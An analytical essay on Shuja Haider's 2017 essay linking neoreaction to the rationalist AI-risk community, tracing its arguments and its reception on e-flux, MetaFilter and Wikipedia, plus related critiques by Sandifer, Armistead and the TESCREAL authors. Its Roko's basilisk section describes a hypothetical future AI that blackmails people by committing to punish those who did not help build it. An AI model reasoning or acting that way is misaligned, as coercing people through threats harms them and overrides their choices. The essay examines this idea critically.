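# Shuja Haider's 2017 essay on AI and neoreaction: its reception and its place in left critiques of AI risk

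## What Haider's essay argued

*The Darkness at the End of the Tunnel*, Shuja Haider's 2017 essay in Viewpoint Magazine, traced links between neoreaction and the rationalist community, an online circle where much early writing on AI risk appeared. Neoreaction (NRx, or the Dark Enlightenment) is an anti-democratic and anti-egalitarian movement that began on blogs in 2007. AI risk is the possibility that very capable AI escapes human control and does catastrophic harm. Haider concluded that the danger worth fearing lies in who builds and owns today's machines.

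Viewpoint Magazine calls itself a "militant research collective" and aims to "reinvent Marxism for our time" from the standpoint of the working class. It published the essay on 28 March 2017, two months after Donald Trump's inauguration. Politico had recently reported, citing an unnamed source, that the blogger Curtis Yarvin was in touch with Trump's strategist Steve Bannon through an intermediary. Yarvin told Vox the idea was "preposterous".

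### The people and the doctrine

Eliezer Yudkowsky launched the forum LessWrong in 2009 as a place to practice better reasoning, and the rationalist community grew up around it. He also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that works on giving future AI systems safe goals. Michael Anissimov was MIRI's media director. According to *Michael Anissimov*, an entry in LessWrong's encyclopedia by Anissimov, Grognor and PeerInfinity, he also co-organized the Singularity Summit from 2009 to 2012.

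Neoreaction has two main writers. Yarvin, a software engineer, published "A Formalist Manifesto" in April 2007 under the name Mencius Moldbug and started his own blog a week later. Nick Land taught philosophy until 1998 at the University of Warwick, where he took over the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (Ccru), a group that mixed French theory with science fiction, cryptography and jungle music. He later moved to Shanghai. In 2012, his essay series "The Dark Enlightenment" turned Yarvin's sprawling posts into a system.

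According to a 2013 TechCrunch overview of the movement, neoreactionaries believe that technology and capitalism have advanced humanity and that democracy has done more harm than good. Yarvin uses "the Cathedral" to mean the power that he thinks really governs liberal societies. Anissimov's glossary defines it as a "self-organizing consensus" of progressives in the universities, the media and the civil service. Yarvin considers it a descendant of the Puritan church, with equality and democracy as its creed. Land uses the word more broadly. In *The Darkness Before the Right*, MacDougald describes Land's Cathedral as something like the sum of all political efforts to hold capitalism back.

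Yarvin and Land want to replace democracy with a state run like a company, with a chief executive and no elections. Land calls it a "gov-corp". Residents would be customers who could leave if they were dissatisfied. Land borrows the terms "voice" and "exit" from the social scientist Albert Hirschman. Voice means taking part in decisions, and exit means going somewhere else. Land would give residents exit but not voice. One of his examples of exit is white flight, the departure of affluent white families from American cities in the middle of the twentieth century. Another version is seasteading, a plan to build sovereign settlements at sea, which the investor Peter Thiel once funded.

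MacDougald sorts neoreactionaries into religious traditionalists, white nationalists and "techno-commercialists", and observes that someone who wants to preserve a pure white race has little in common with a futurist who wants to engineer a new species. Most of the movement nonetheless explains inequality by heredity, and these explanations often become plainly racist.

### Machines and their makers

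Haider starts with machine learning. Google had just rebuilt its translation service around a neural network, which learned from large volumes of text, whereas older systems followed grammatical rules. Another Google program, Deep Dream, scans an image for patterns it has learned and adds them to the picture. Its programmers had trained it on human faces and pets, so it finds eyes and dogs everywhere. Haider concludes that the conscious and unconscious desires of a machine's creators enter into its development, however autonomous that development looks, which would make the culture of Silicon Valley everyone's concern.

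Most of the evidence for this comes near the end of the essay. Microsoft released a chatbot, Tay, on Twitter in March 2016. Users of the message board 4chan got it to deny the Holocaust, and Microsoft withdrew it after 16 hours. The news organization ProPublica found that an algorithm for predicting reoffending wrongly labeled black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. The researcher Heather Roff pointed out that engineers tend to give military robots male bodies and digital assistants female voices.

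These cases show that training data and design choices can introduce prejudice into a product. Haider makes a stronger claim: "The further right Silicon Valley shifts, the more dangerous their machines will become." None of the three cases ties a harmful output to the political opinions of the people who made the system. Tay's makers wanted it to be innocuous, and strangers corrupted it. Roff's example comes closest, since somebody chose those bodies and voices, but conventional ideas about gender are not limited to the right of the technology industry. Haider also mentions Palantir, Thiel's data-mining company, which supplies software to American intelligence agencies. Thiel's politics may well matter there, though through the choice of customers and not through anything a program learned.

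### Roko's basilisk and hyperstition

The essay's central story is about a July 2010 post on the forum LessWrong, in which a user called Roko argued that a future AI might punish people who had known about it but had not helped create it. Others named the idea Roko's basilisk, after the mythical reptile that kills with a glance, because just hearing the argument was supposed to put people in danger.

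The reasoning comes from decision theory, and Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk*, the community's own account of the affair, begins with the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get $10 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other player gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so standard causal decision theory recommends it. But if you are playing against an exact copy of yourself, the copy will do whatever you do, so the only possible results are $10 each or $1 each, and cooperating is better. Yudkowsky had proposed a "timeless decision theory" that accounts for such correlations between agents' choices.

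Roko noticed that the correlation might also hold across time and support blackmail. In one example, the later agent, Bob, is a program that does things the earlier agent, Alice, likes if she left him money and things she dislikes if she did not. If Alice knows Bob's code and is certain that he will one day exist, she seems to have a reason to pay him now. Roko replaced Bob with a benevolent superintelligence. Such an AI would want people to have built it sooner, so it might have committed itself to punishing anyone who knew about threats to human survival and did not give all their disposable income to averting them. Roko took this as a reason never to build the kind of AI that Yudkowsky had in mind.

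Commenters on LessWrong mostly rejected the argument, reasoning that once the AI exists, it cannot change the past, so punishing people for it wastes resources. Yudkowsky added in 2014 that even under less standard decision theories, a blackmailer would prefer that its victims believe the threat and then not carry it out. A victim would need very detailed knowledge of the AI to rule out that bluff, and he thought nobody on Earth had it. In 2010, however, he had answered Roko angrily in capitals, deleted the post and banned the subject for several years. He said he worried that thinking about a blackmailer in enough detail could give it a motive, though he also wrote that he doubted anyone foolish enough to try knew enough to succeed.

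Haider admits to simplifying, but some of his changes affect the argument. In the essay, the AI acts from a survival instinct, and the lesson is that anyone who knows of it must help build it. Haider omits Roko's own conclusion, that nobody should build such an AI. He also describes Yudkowsky as "debunking Roko's mathematics", although Yudkowsky's comment contains no mathematics. He reports "terrible nightmares" among the rationalists of LessWrong, but Roko used that phrase about one anonymous person at Yudkowsky's institute.

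The basilisk matters to Haider as a theory of cause and effect in which a prediction produces the thing it predicts. Land called this "hyperstition". In the interview *Hyperstition* (Carstens and Land, 2009), he explains that superstitions are merely false beliefs, while hyperstitions "function causally to bring about their own reality". His clearest example is cyberspace, a fictional idea that attracted the investment that made it real. *Hyperstition Myth Science Cyclops* reproduces the Ccru's older, stranger definition, which includes a fiction that works as a time-traveling device and a "call to the Old Ones", the monstrous gods of H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories.

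Land's cyberspace example of hyperstition works through people who believe in an idea and spend money on it. The basilisk would work the same way if fear of punishment drove people to build the punishing machine, but Haider names nobody who did so. The essay also suggests that Roko has given a future AI the idea, because his post will be in the archive from which it learns. That is easier to picture than blackmail across time, but it is Haider's interpretation. Yudkowsky was worried about people modeling an AI closely, not about an AI reading old forum threads. Later in the essay, Haider also calls biased machine learning a case of hyperstition, which stretches the word to cover any influence of beliefs on technology. Land coined the word in the 1990s, long before Roko's post, and Haider gives no sign that Roko had read him. The likeness is real enough as a literary observation, but it isn't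 evidence that Land influenced Roko.

### From the forum to neoreaction

Haider uses Anissimov to connect the basilisk to neoreaction. He quotes an old remark by Anissimov, that people wrongly think of the future as something that happens to them and "not something we create", and presents it as the moral of the basilisk. He then asks what kind of future "we" are creating, and answers that Anissimov and Land are both neoreactionaries. Any technology enthusiast might make the same remark, but it sounds sinister here because Haider places it between the basilisk and neoreaction.

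The facts about Anissimov are still solid. He had been the public voice of MIRI, the best-known AI-risk organization, and became a prominent neoreactionary. He left MIRI in 2013, opened a neoreactionary forum called MoreRight, and went on to publish books that include a white nationalist manifesto. Haider relies on a sentence in Breitbart, the right-wing news site, for his larger claim that the movement itself grew out of debates on LessWrong.

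Haider's essay acknowledges Yudkowsky's opposition to neoreaction, quoting his statement "I am actively hostile to neoreaction". It also suggests that Anissimov left MIRI because it was no place for his views. Elizabeth Sandifer, who wrote a book about Yudkowsky, Yarvin and Land, likewise states in Eruditorum Press' *Neoreaction, Rationalism, and Eliezer Yudkowsky* that Yudkowsky "is not a neoreactionary".

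Land never worked for MIRI, and the essay connects him to the rationalists only through parallels. His link to Yarvin is clear, since he wrote a long series of essays expounding Yarvin's ideas. To tie Land to the basilisk, Haider quotes a line from Land's Warwick years that describes the history of capitalism as "an invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence, and comments that for Land the basilisk was already here. Haider also points out that a libertarian blogger, Arnold Kling, first called Yarvin a "neo-reactionary" in the same week as Roko's post, and that "Dark Enlightenment" distorts Yudkowsky's earlier phrase "New Enlightenment". The timing is a coincidence, and although the name may be an allusion, Haider does not show that Land intended one.

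Land and Yudkowsky want opposite things from AI. Yudkowsky has spent his career working toward making a vastly superior AI serve human purposes. MacDougald reports that Land ridicules this hope and thinks any attempt to prevent such an AI's arrival is futile. Haider half acknowledges the opposition when he describes a 2017 conference on AI principles at Asilomar, in California, as an assembly of the "Human Security System", Land's dismissive name for humanity's defenses against merging with technology.

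### Neoreaction and the mainstream

Haider argues that neoreaction is not very strange, although he introduces it as the strangest growth in Silicon Valley. It "gets no credit" for its ideas, which respectable people had already circulated. Trump promised to run the country as he had run his company, and Woodrow Wilson had treated government similarly in an 1887 essay. Free-market economists such as Friedrich Hayek and Milton Friedman had long pictured the citizen as a participant in a market. In 1994 The New Republic, a liberal magazine, printed excerpts from *The Bell Curve*, which attributed the poverty of minorities to lower cognitive ability. After Trump's election it ran a call for rich coastal states to go their own way, which Land linked to with the comment "simply, yes".

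Haider develops this argument most fully in discussing what Land calls "hyperracism". Land sorts people by ethnicity and also by wealth and status, which he treats as "a strong proxy for IQ". He expects a genetic elite, mostly white and Asian, to separate itself from everyone else, eventually by colonizing space. Haider sees this as the ordinary belief in meritocracy with its implications spelled out. If people hold the positions they deserve, then the poor deserve to be poor, and the results of empire and inherited advantage start to look like the results of DNA. Haider writes that Land admits where the fantasy of meritocracy leads, while liberals who believe in it do not.

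MacDougald had made a similar case about democracy. Land quotes the American founders on the dangers of popular rule, and his account of politicians buying votes draws heavily on mainstream scholars such as Mancur Olson and James Buchanan. Neoreactionaries only go one step further by proposing to abolish elections.

Together, Haider and MacDougald show convincingly that the movement's materials are second-hand. But Haider also calls the movement's conclusions "necessary", which is harder to defend. A person can believe that talent should be rewarded without believing that it is distributed by ancestry, and Land's theory depends on the second belief. A person can also want a businesslike government without wanting to abolish the vote.

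This argument also weakens the previous one. If neoreaction follows from ideas that circulated in The New Republic and economics departments, then a forum for amateur logicians was at most one of many places where people could arrive at it.

### The machine in the present

Haider develops his own remedy from a dispute about accelerationism, the view that the technological and economic forces of capitalism should be sped up. Land holds the right-wing version and wants the process to continue without regard for human beings. Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek proposed a left-wing version in a 2013 manifesto, arguing that capitalism now constrains technology, delivering "marginally better consumer gadgetry" where people had expected space travel, and that the left should free technology for egalitarian ends. Haider finds this a worthy goal but thinks it more pressing to ask "who owns the existing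 machines, here and now, and who builds them?"

Haider's essay says that the people who build and run the machines, "from titans like Peter Thiel to cult figures like Curtis Yarvin", have an openly totalitarian tendency. Two men are a small sample of an industry, and the only broader evidence Haider offers at this point is that donations from Silicon Valley's political committees shifted toward the Republicans in 2016. "Totalitarian" is a doubtful description even of Yarvin's program. MacDougald, who dislikes the program, finds neither mass mobilization nor a cult of violence in it and calls it a rigid capitalist technocracy. Haider has better evidence for the concentration of wealth, citing Oxfam's figure that eight men, including Bill Gates and Mark Zuckerberg, owned as much as half the world's population.

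At the Asilomar conference, the economist Andrew McAfee dismissed "Terminator scenarios" and showed figures on the erosion of the middle class. If the trends continued, he said, people would "rise up well before the machines do". Haider builds on this point in the essay's closing lines, telling readers to forget "time-traveling killer robots" and focus on the capitalist machine, which he says they must shut down themselves.

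Haider does not argue that superintelligence is impossible, or even unlikely. The essay's opening pages treat Google's translation system as a step toward the open-ended intelligence that human infants have. McAfee's remark is a guess about which problem will come first. Biased algorithms and concentrated ownership are reasons to act on those problems now, but they do not change the chance of losing control of a more capable system. A reader could accept everything Haider says about Thiel and Palantir and still think Yudkowsky is right to worry.

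## How readers and later writers used the essay

The earliest notice of Haider's essay seems to be *Neoreactionism*, a short unsigned post on a discussion forum run by the art journal e-flux. The post has no date, but its writer treats Donald Trump's election as recent news. The passage it quotes from the essay describes the seasteading promoter Patri Friedman as Yarvin's "former business partner". The current Viewpoint Magazine text describes him as Yarvin's "on-and-off co-conspirator", so the e-flux writer probably copied an early version that Haider or an editor later changed.

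People in the art world had their own reasons to be interested in neoreaction. Early in 2017, the London gallery LD50 held a conference and exhibition with neoreactionary speakers, including Land, and protesters forced the gallery to close. In April, e-flux's journal published an essay on neoreactionaries by the philosopher Yuk Hui.

### The Republican Party

According to the e-flux post, Haider "makes clear" that neoreaction is "a central element of the Republican Party". He doesn't claim this, and he mentions the party only in the remark about donations from Silicon Valley's political committees. He does show that some conservative writers knew Yarvin's vocabulary. Kevin Williamson of National Review, Rod Dreher of The American Conservative and Ross Douthat of The New York Times had all referred to the Cathedral. Land also published a column in The Daily Caller, a right-wing news site,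 a month before the 2016 election. But these are journalists, not party officials, and nobody had confirmed Yarvin's alleged contact with Bannon.

Much of Haider's evidence concerns liberals. Woodrow Wilson was a Democrat, and the excerpts from *The Bell Curve* appeared in The New Republic. In 2017 The Atlantic presented Bannon's alleged contact with Yarvin as a sign of Bannon's radicalism, and described him as believing in a "clash of civilizations". Haider points out that the magazine itself had introduced that phrase into discussions of world politics, in a 1990 article by the historian Bernard Lewis. He argues that neoreaction's ideas were respectable in both parties before neoreaction existed, not that neoreactionaries hold a central place in one of them. The e-flux writer comes closer to this argument a sentence earlier, when mentioning the essay's "strange and disturbing connections"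 between entrepreneurs, bloggers and liberal publications.

Later events have made the summary look more accurate than it was. JD Vance cited Yarvin as an influence before becoming vice president, and Yarvin attended an inaugural gala for Trump in January 2025. But an adviser to Vance said the two had met "like once", and having admirers in an administration is not the same as being central to a party.

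The post mentions AI only in a picture caption and leaves out LessWrong. The passage it reproduces covers gov-corps, bitcoin, seasteading and Elon Musk's interest in Mars.

### The MetaFilter discussion

In February 2018, almost a year after publication, a member of the link-sharing site MetaFilter posted the essay under a title adapted from Lovecraft, *In its house at R'lyeh, dead AI waits Deep Dreaming* (2018). The discussion lasted four days, though much of the later part was an argument about Musk's tunnels and whether public transport should make a profit.

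Most of the people who commented on the essay itself liked it. One wrote "Wow, this essay went everywhere" and compared it to William Gibson's novels, which are set in the present but read like science fiction. Another found it so wide-ranging that objecting to any single point felt like nitpicking. A third went back to an older MetaFilter thread on the Dark Enlightenment and was dismayed at how casually members had dismissed the movement's prospects.

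The member who brought up Gibson also doubted that the basilisk, neoreaction, the alt-right and capitalism were as closely connected as Haider thought. Haider has a reasonable case for tying neoreaction to capitalism, since the gov-corp is a company and he can name the economists who prepared the ground for it. But the doubt is justified for the basilisk. Near the end of the essay, Haider tries to connect the basilisk to capitalism by citing the critic Benjamin Noys, who had compared Land's picture of capitalism to the shoggoth, a shapeless slave creature in Lovecraft's fiction. Haider calls the shoggoth "Basiliskesque" and adds that its body is covered in eyes, like a Deep Dream image. These resemblances between monsters reflect Land's taste in metaphors, but they aren't evidence that fear of a future AI has any connection with the way capitalism works.

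A commenter called kewb suggested a different link. In kewb's view, people preoccupied with the Singularity, the point at which machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence, have built a shared simulation and now mistake it for reality. Another member thought this explained the connection more concisely than Haider had. But it only describes an error these people might share, and doesn't explain why some of them became monarchists while Yudkowsky did not.

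One complaint was that anyone who takes Roko's basilisk seriously doesn't deserve to be taken seriously. If it was aimed at Haider, it is mistaken, because he tells the story as a fable with a moral and is joking when he apologizes to readers for exposing them to it.

#### Deep Dream

The most technical objection came from a member with the username "allegedly", who thought Haider was "way off base" about Deep Dream. Haider had written that the desires of a machine's creators enter into its "ostensibly autonomous development". The commenter replied that Deep Dream has nothing to do with autonomous development, and that it helps researchers see how a neural network works inside, with the network understood as a limited tool whose abilities depend on its inputs and settings.

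This is an unfair reading of that sentence. "Ostensibly" shows that Haider also doubts the autonomy, and he explains all the dogs by saying that programmers trained the network on pets. He and his critic agree that the output depends on what people put in.

The objection is stronger against the surrounding paragraphs. Haider introduces neural networks with a line spoken by the Terminator, compares Google's translation program to an infant, and calls Deep Dream's pictures evidence of a "thought process". These choices encourage the idea of a mysterious machine mind, which was the commenter's complaint. "Desires" also overstates a decision to use photographs of pets. If researchers can inspect a network as the commenter describes, that is also a problem for Haider's later prediction that the politics of the technology industry will "invisibly shape" society through biased data, because some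 of that influence should be visible to anyone who looks for it.

#### Elon Musk

Several members objected to how Haider treated Musk. Haider uses "White Flight to Mars" as a heading, and elsewhere groups him with Thiel under "technological authoritarianism", in contrast to the consumer-friendly liberalism of Bill Gates and Steve Jobs. One member apparently thought Haider had confused billionaires buying refuges in New Zealand in case society collapses with a plan to settle a second planet in case an asteroid hits Earth. Mars, the member wrote, would be "a lousy escape plan for billionaires". Another asked why Musk did not belong with Jobs.

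The objection holds on the essay's own evidence. Haider concedes that Musk does not use neoreactionary language, then declares him committed to exit "in his own way" without quoting anything Musk said about leaving a society behind. The other evidence is a Tesla employee's complaint about working conditions, Musk's role advising Trump, and Yarvin's remark to Vox that Musk would be his choice as America's CEO-king. Yarvin's remark reflects his own views rather than Musk's. The employee's complaint may well be fair, but it does not show that Musk holds neoreactionary views.

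The commenters' practical point about Mars is a weaker objection to Haider's account of Land. Land expected space travel to work as a "highly-selective genetic filter", but he never predicted an all-white colony. The commenters argued that early settlers would be trained professionals taking serious risks, and one predicted from this that the first colony would not be all white. A settlement open only to healthy, level-headed specialists would at least be selective, though Land had no good reason to claim that the selection would be genetic.

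Musk has since become a better example for Haider's purposes, though his later career does not supply the argument that the essay lacked in 2017. In 2025 he led the Department of Government Efficiency, an effort to cut the federal workforce that journalists compared to Yarvin's slogan "retire all government employees".

#### Land's breakdown and Sandifer's book

A member called mhum asked what had happened to Land and whether he got better. Haider quotes Robin Mackay, a former student, who wrote that Land "did 'go mad'", and later reports that Land claimed to be inhabited by entities with names such as Vauung. In Haider's account, Land then resigns, vanishes and turns up in Shanghai as a journalist, with no explanation of what happened or whether he recovered. Land himself has written of perhaps a year of "fanatical abuse" of amphetamines, and he had a breakdown in the early 2000s. Haider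 did not follow up the clue in Mackay's memory of him "quivering with stimulants", and this omission makes Land's madness look like part of his philosophy.

In the comment with the most favorites (16), a member called the essay "basically a precis" of Sandifer's *Neoreaction a Basilisk*. A second member agreed and thought the book explained the connections more clearly. A third started the book on their advice and found it "tedious and preachy" for about a hundred pages before it improved.

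Haider's essay certainly overlaps with Sandifer's book *Neoreaction a Basilisk*. The excerpt published by Eruditorum Press introduces Yudkowsky, Yarvin and Land as the three main characters, and the title joins the same two subjects as Haider's essay. Haider lists earlier surveys of neoreaction in TechCrunch, The Baffler and The Awl but never mentions Sandifer. Still, nobody in the thread compared any passages, and two writers looking for links between LessWrong and neoreaction would be likely to settle on the same three men. Their arguments also differ, since the excerpt presents Yarvin as something like a failed Marxist, whereas Haider presents him as a free-market liberal without the politeness. Anissimov, who is not one of Sandifer's three, is the most important figure in Haider's account of how people got from AI risk to neoreaction. "Précis" is too strong a word for the essay on this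 evidence, although Haider could have mentioned the book.

Hardly anyone in the discussion asked whether advanced AI might be dangerous. The closest comment was a joke about survivors living in Musk's tunnels after Skynet, the hostile computer in the *Terminator* films, becomes self-aware.

### A source on neoreactionary doctrine

The essay's most visible use today is on Wikipedia. In early December 2026, the article "Dark Enlightenment" cited it 19 times, more often than it cited any of the other 96 entries in its reference list. A Gizmodo article on startup cities came next with 13 citations, most of them in the section on that subject, followed by a scholarly chapter by Andrew Jones with 12.

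| What editors cite Haider for | Citations |
|---|---|
| Yarvin's labels for himself and the libertarian writers who influenced him | 4 |
| The Cathedral | 3 |
| Gov-corps, exit and seasteading | 3 |
| Remarks by Land on democracy, the left and the alt-right | 3 |
| Race and heredity | 2 |
| The description of neoreactionary ideas as feudalist | 2 |
| Yarvin's alleged contact with Bannon | 1 |
| Thiel's remark that freedom and democracy are incompatible | 1 |

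None of the 19 citations supports a claim about LessWrong or AI risk, and the Wikipedia article does not mention LessWrong. Editors have used Haider's essay as a convenient collection of other people's quotations. Land's remark "Democracy tends to fascism" comes from his Daily Caller column, and he gave The Atlantic the line about neoreaction being "a prophetic warning" of the alt-right. The definition of the Cathedral is Anissimov's. A Wikipedia reader who follows the footnotes to Haider's essay therefore still has to go from there to the original source.

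The article makes some small errors in its use of Haider's essay. It cites Haider when describing neoreactionary ideas as "feudalist", but he wrote that the libertarian theorist Hans-Hermann Hoppe admits his own system is essentially feudal. Haider called Hoppe a forefather of the movement and said only that neoreactionaries do not deny sounding medieval. The article also places competing "gov-corps" in Yarvin's 2007 manifesto, whereas Haider attributes the term to Land. Haider's wording may be partly to blame for a third error. He wrote, "Along with Yarvin, Land cites a 2009 essay by Peter Thiel," and the editors took this to mean that Thiel had inspired both men. The more natural reading is that Land cites both Yarvin and Thiel, especially as Yarvin had started his blog two years before Thiel's essay appeared.

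According to the footnote, an editor last consulted the essay on 21 February 2025, a month after Trump's second inauguration, when newspapers were again writing about Yarvin's influence. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that this coverage revived interest in the essay, which was then almost eight years old.

Two other Wikipedia articles use the more speculative part of the essay. "Hyperstition" cites it twice, once for the origin of the word and once for the claim that people have described Roko's basilisk as a hyperstition. The wording of that claim is accurate but could suggest that many people have said this, when Haider is the only source given. "Nick Land" also cites the essay twice, for the meaning of hyperstition and for Haider's judgment that Land's "Dark Enlightenment" series is the foundation of the neoreactionary canon.

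Academic use of the essay is less evident. It appears in the bibliography of at least one scholarly article, alongside Hui's e-flux essay, David Harvey's history of neoliberalism and David Hursh's book on corporate school reform. Listed with these works, Haider's essay looks like a source on recent capitalism, much as it was for e-flux.

### Replies from the people it discussed

A preliminary search found no direct reply from Yudkowsky, Land or Yarvin, and no discussion of the essay on LessWrong, Reddit or Hacker News. The search was not thorough enough to show that none exists.

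The search for this report found no direct reply to Haider from Scott Alexander, a prominent rationalist blogger who wrote a 30,000-word rebuttal of neoreaction in its early years. In a retrospective about a decade later, Astral Codex Ten's *What Ever Happened To Neoreaction?*, he complains about press coverage of the movement without mentioning Haider. He theorizes that people who disliked the technology industry wanted to call it right-wing, grew tired of writing about Thiel and turned to Yarvin. He says some of them then harassed bloggers who had argued against neoreaction, including him.

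Part of this complaint fits Haider, who relies heavily on Thiel and Yarvin. Alexander answers that kind of argument by saying that tech company employees lean Democratic by ten to one. This is compatible with the shift in donations that Haider mentions, because political committees can shift their giving toward Republicans while employees keep voting for Democrats. The charge of mistaking opponents for supporters does not fit Haider, because he quotes Yudkowsky's hostility to neoreaction and does not discuss Alexander.

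## Other critics who link AI-risk thinking to reactionary politics

Haider lists three earlier surveys of neoreaction: one in TechCrunch in 2013, one by Corey Pein in The Baffler in 2014, and MacDougald's in The Awl in 2015, which turned attention from Yarvin to Land. He leaves out Josephine Armistead's *The Silicon Ideology* (2016), an online essay that makes a bolder claim about LessWrong than Haider does.

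Armistead sees neoreaction as a new form of fascism. Like the critic Walter Benjamin, she holds that fascism gives people the excitement of a revolution while leaving property with its owners, and that it grows where a revolution has failed. She thinks this describes the years after the 2008 financial crisis, when the left had neither a strong organization nor a convincing account of the crash. She calls LessWrong an "incubation centre" for neoreactionary ideas. She says the forum's goal was a friendly superintelligence that would rule people for their own good, and she finds this goal "fundamentally compatible" with neoreaction. She adds that some neoreactionaries would like to be ruled by a superintelligent machine.

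The two hopes are similar, since both give great power to a ruler whom nobody can vote out. But Yarvin's blog is two years older than LessWrong, so the forum can at most have helped his ideas spread. Armistead cites no discussion there where this happened. She also counts LessWrong as part of neoreaction's "academic" wing, alongside the blogs of Yarvin, Land and Anissimov, and so ignores Yudkowsky's open hostility to the movement. She ends by urging opponents to use neoreactionaries' own tactics against them, especially doxxing, the publication of private personal details. Someone who hosts a copy of the essay has added a note disagreeing with its conclusion.

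### Sandifer's "Neoreaction a Basilisk"

Elizabeth Sandifer's book came out in two stages. Its crowdfunding campaign opened on 1 May 2016, as the book's editor David Gerard (2016) announced in *“Neoreaction a Basilisk” … is kickstarting*, and backers received early editions of the title essay. The wider edition, which Eruditorum Press describes as seven essays "about the alt-right and the end of the world", followed in 2017. A Goodreads reviewer noted on 12 December that the full version was now on sale. Haider's essay appeared between the two, in March 2017, so he could have seen only the backers' edition or the excerpts online.

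The title essay starts from the premise "let us assume that we are fucked" and discusses Yudkowsky, Yarvin and Land together. In a May 2016 post for Eruditorum Press, Sandifer admitted that Yudkowsky was the odd man out. She said she included him because she considered him a crackpot and likes crackpots, and because she needed somebody in the book "who wasn't evil".

Sandifer connected Yudkowsky with Yarvin and Land through the people and places they had in common. Yudkowsky got his start on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson's blog, where Yarvin commented. Peter Thiel gave money to both men. Yarvin had also written about Yudkowsky, rejecting him with what Sandifer considered the ardor of a former believer. Scott Alexander, whom Yudkowsky had strongly influenced, wrote both a sympathetic summary of neoreaction and a rebuttal of it, and Land put him in a novella as a character called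 Alex Scott. Sandifer also reported that, according to numerous people who had been active on LessWrong, a significant part of the community had been openly neoreactionary in its busier days and a larger part had been willing to take such ideas seriously.

All this shows that the two groups read each other and argued, but it is weaker evidence that they agreed. Yarvin's comments on a blog are little evidence of what the other people who wrote there believed, and Thiel's donations are mainly evidence of his own views. The report about LessWrong's members would matter most, but Sandifer names no witnesses and gives no numbers. Her first example of someone active in both circles, a blogger called nydwracu, is also awkward for her argument. In what appears to be his own comment under the post, he writes that only "maybe 1/3 of the rationalists" have not blocked him.

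Sandifer thought it self-evident that a writer could move between these topics, and said the book had purposes other than proving the connection. She apologized for any passage that made Yudkowsky look like a neoreactionary. The book also discusses the anticolonial writer Frantz Fanon and the socialist novelist China Miéville, and she pointed out that nobody would conclude from this that Yarvin was a socialist. In an excerpt that Eruditorum Press published in April 2016, she distinguishes "the neoreactionary movement proper" from the broader rationalist movement.

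The blurb, also from Eruditorum Press, was less careful. It introduces Yarvin through the comment section of Overcoming Bias, describes Yudkowsky as a man who once panicked because a program from the future threatened him, and suggests that the combination may doom humanity. Yet Sandifer's own post says that Yudkowsky does not believe in the basilisk and that it "didn't actually freak out a huge number of people". Haider wrote a year later that it caused "panic, outrage" among the rationalists of LessWrong. Sandifer is more credible here because she played down a story she had good reason to exaggerate. Her title depends on it, and her editor was the main author of the article on the basilisk at RationalWiki, a site largely hostile to Yudkowsky. Some people may well have been frightened, since one of her readers mentions advice for them in that article, but Haider's "panic" describes Yudkowsky's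 angry reply better than the forum's reaction.

Sandifer and Haider have similar views of liberalism. Sandifer explains that Land values Yarvin because Yarvin reduces individual liberty to the right to say no and leave. On this reading, Western liberalism "finally owns up to its true nature" in Yarvin's work. Haider makes much the same point about Land and meritocracy.

#### How rationalists responded

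Some people accused Sandifer of slandering rationalists as part of a communist propaganda campaign. Yudkowsky had worried about the association with neoreaction. Sandifer wrote in *Basilisk a Reaction*, her Eruditorum Press roundup of responses, that he then told everyone to stop talking about her book and referred to it only as "CENSORED". She found this consistent with his treatment of Roko's post.

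Other rationalists and their readers engaged with the book at length. The blogger nostalgebraist wrote a long, mixed series of posts that led Sandifer to improve some passages in her draft. Another, psybersecurity, disliked the book for reasons Sandifer thought sensible. A third, socialjusticemunchkin, parodied its style in a ten-part review that omitted part nine, because Yarvin had never finished the ninth part of one of his series. Sandifer was promoting the book and chose which responses to link to, so her roundup is not a fair sample. It does show that she offered review copies to her targets and that several of them read the book closely.

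Academics also wrote about the subject. Adam Riggio reviewed the book in 2016 for the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective. In 2019 the art journal Third Text published Ana Teixeira Pinto's "Capitalism with a Transhuman Face", whose subtitle includes the phrase "the afterlife of fascism".

### The TESCREAL bundle

Transhumanism was also the starting point for a broader critique by Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who had once been a longtermist. They coined the acronym TESCREAL while Torres was editing a series on eugenics for Truthdig, as the publisher explains in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* The term came into use in 2023, and their paper "The TESCREAL Bundle" appeared in the journal First Monday in April 2024. Its seven parts are easiest to follow in the definitions that Ozy Brennan gives in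 *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a critical reply in the magazine Asterisk:

- **Transhumanism** is the belief that people should develop technologies to enhance themselves, for example by living indefinitely.
- **Extropianism** is the belief that humanity should settle space and create or become many kinds of "posthuman" minds.
- **Singularitarianism** is the belief that humans will create a superhuman intelligence in the medium-term future.
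- **Cosmism** means nearly the same as Extropianism.
- **Rationalism** is the rationalist community that Yudkowsky founded.
- **Effective altruism** is a community that uses reason and evidence to improve the world as much as possible.
- **Longtermism** is the belief that effects on the long-term future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

Gebru and Torres connect AI-risk thinking to reactionary politics through eugenics, the attempt to improve the human stock. Neoreaction is not one of the seven ideologies in their TESCREAL bundle. The biologist Julian Huxley, a president of the British Eugenics Society, popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957, and Globaia, which has turned their paper into a public guide, dates the organized transhumanist movement to the late 1980s. Anuja Jaiswal's summary, *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), distinguishes a first wave of eugenics, which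 controlled who had children and could change a population only over generations, from a second that looks to biotechnology, which might change people much faster.

In this account, the movement sees artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities at least as broad as a human's, as the means to utopia. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, summarizes the argument that the values motivating much of the race to build AGI come from the Anglo-American eugenics tradition, and that many of that tradition's attitudes, including racism, ableism and sexism, survive in the movement. As a result, the page argues, the movement's systems harm marginalized groups and centralize power, while its members use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to avoid accountability.

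This genealogical argument judges an idea by where it came from and who held it. Descent from eugenics is most plausible for transhumanism, where the critics can point to Huxley, and less plausible for effective altruism, which on Brennan's definition involves no view about improving the species. Proving the descent would not settle much by itself, since Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, also developed the statistical idea of correlation, which researchers still use. The claim that discriminatory attitudes persist would matter more, but it depends on evidence about people working today.

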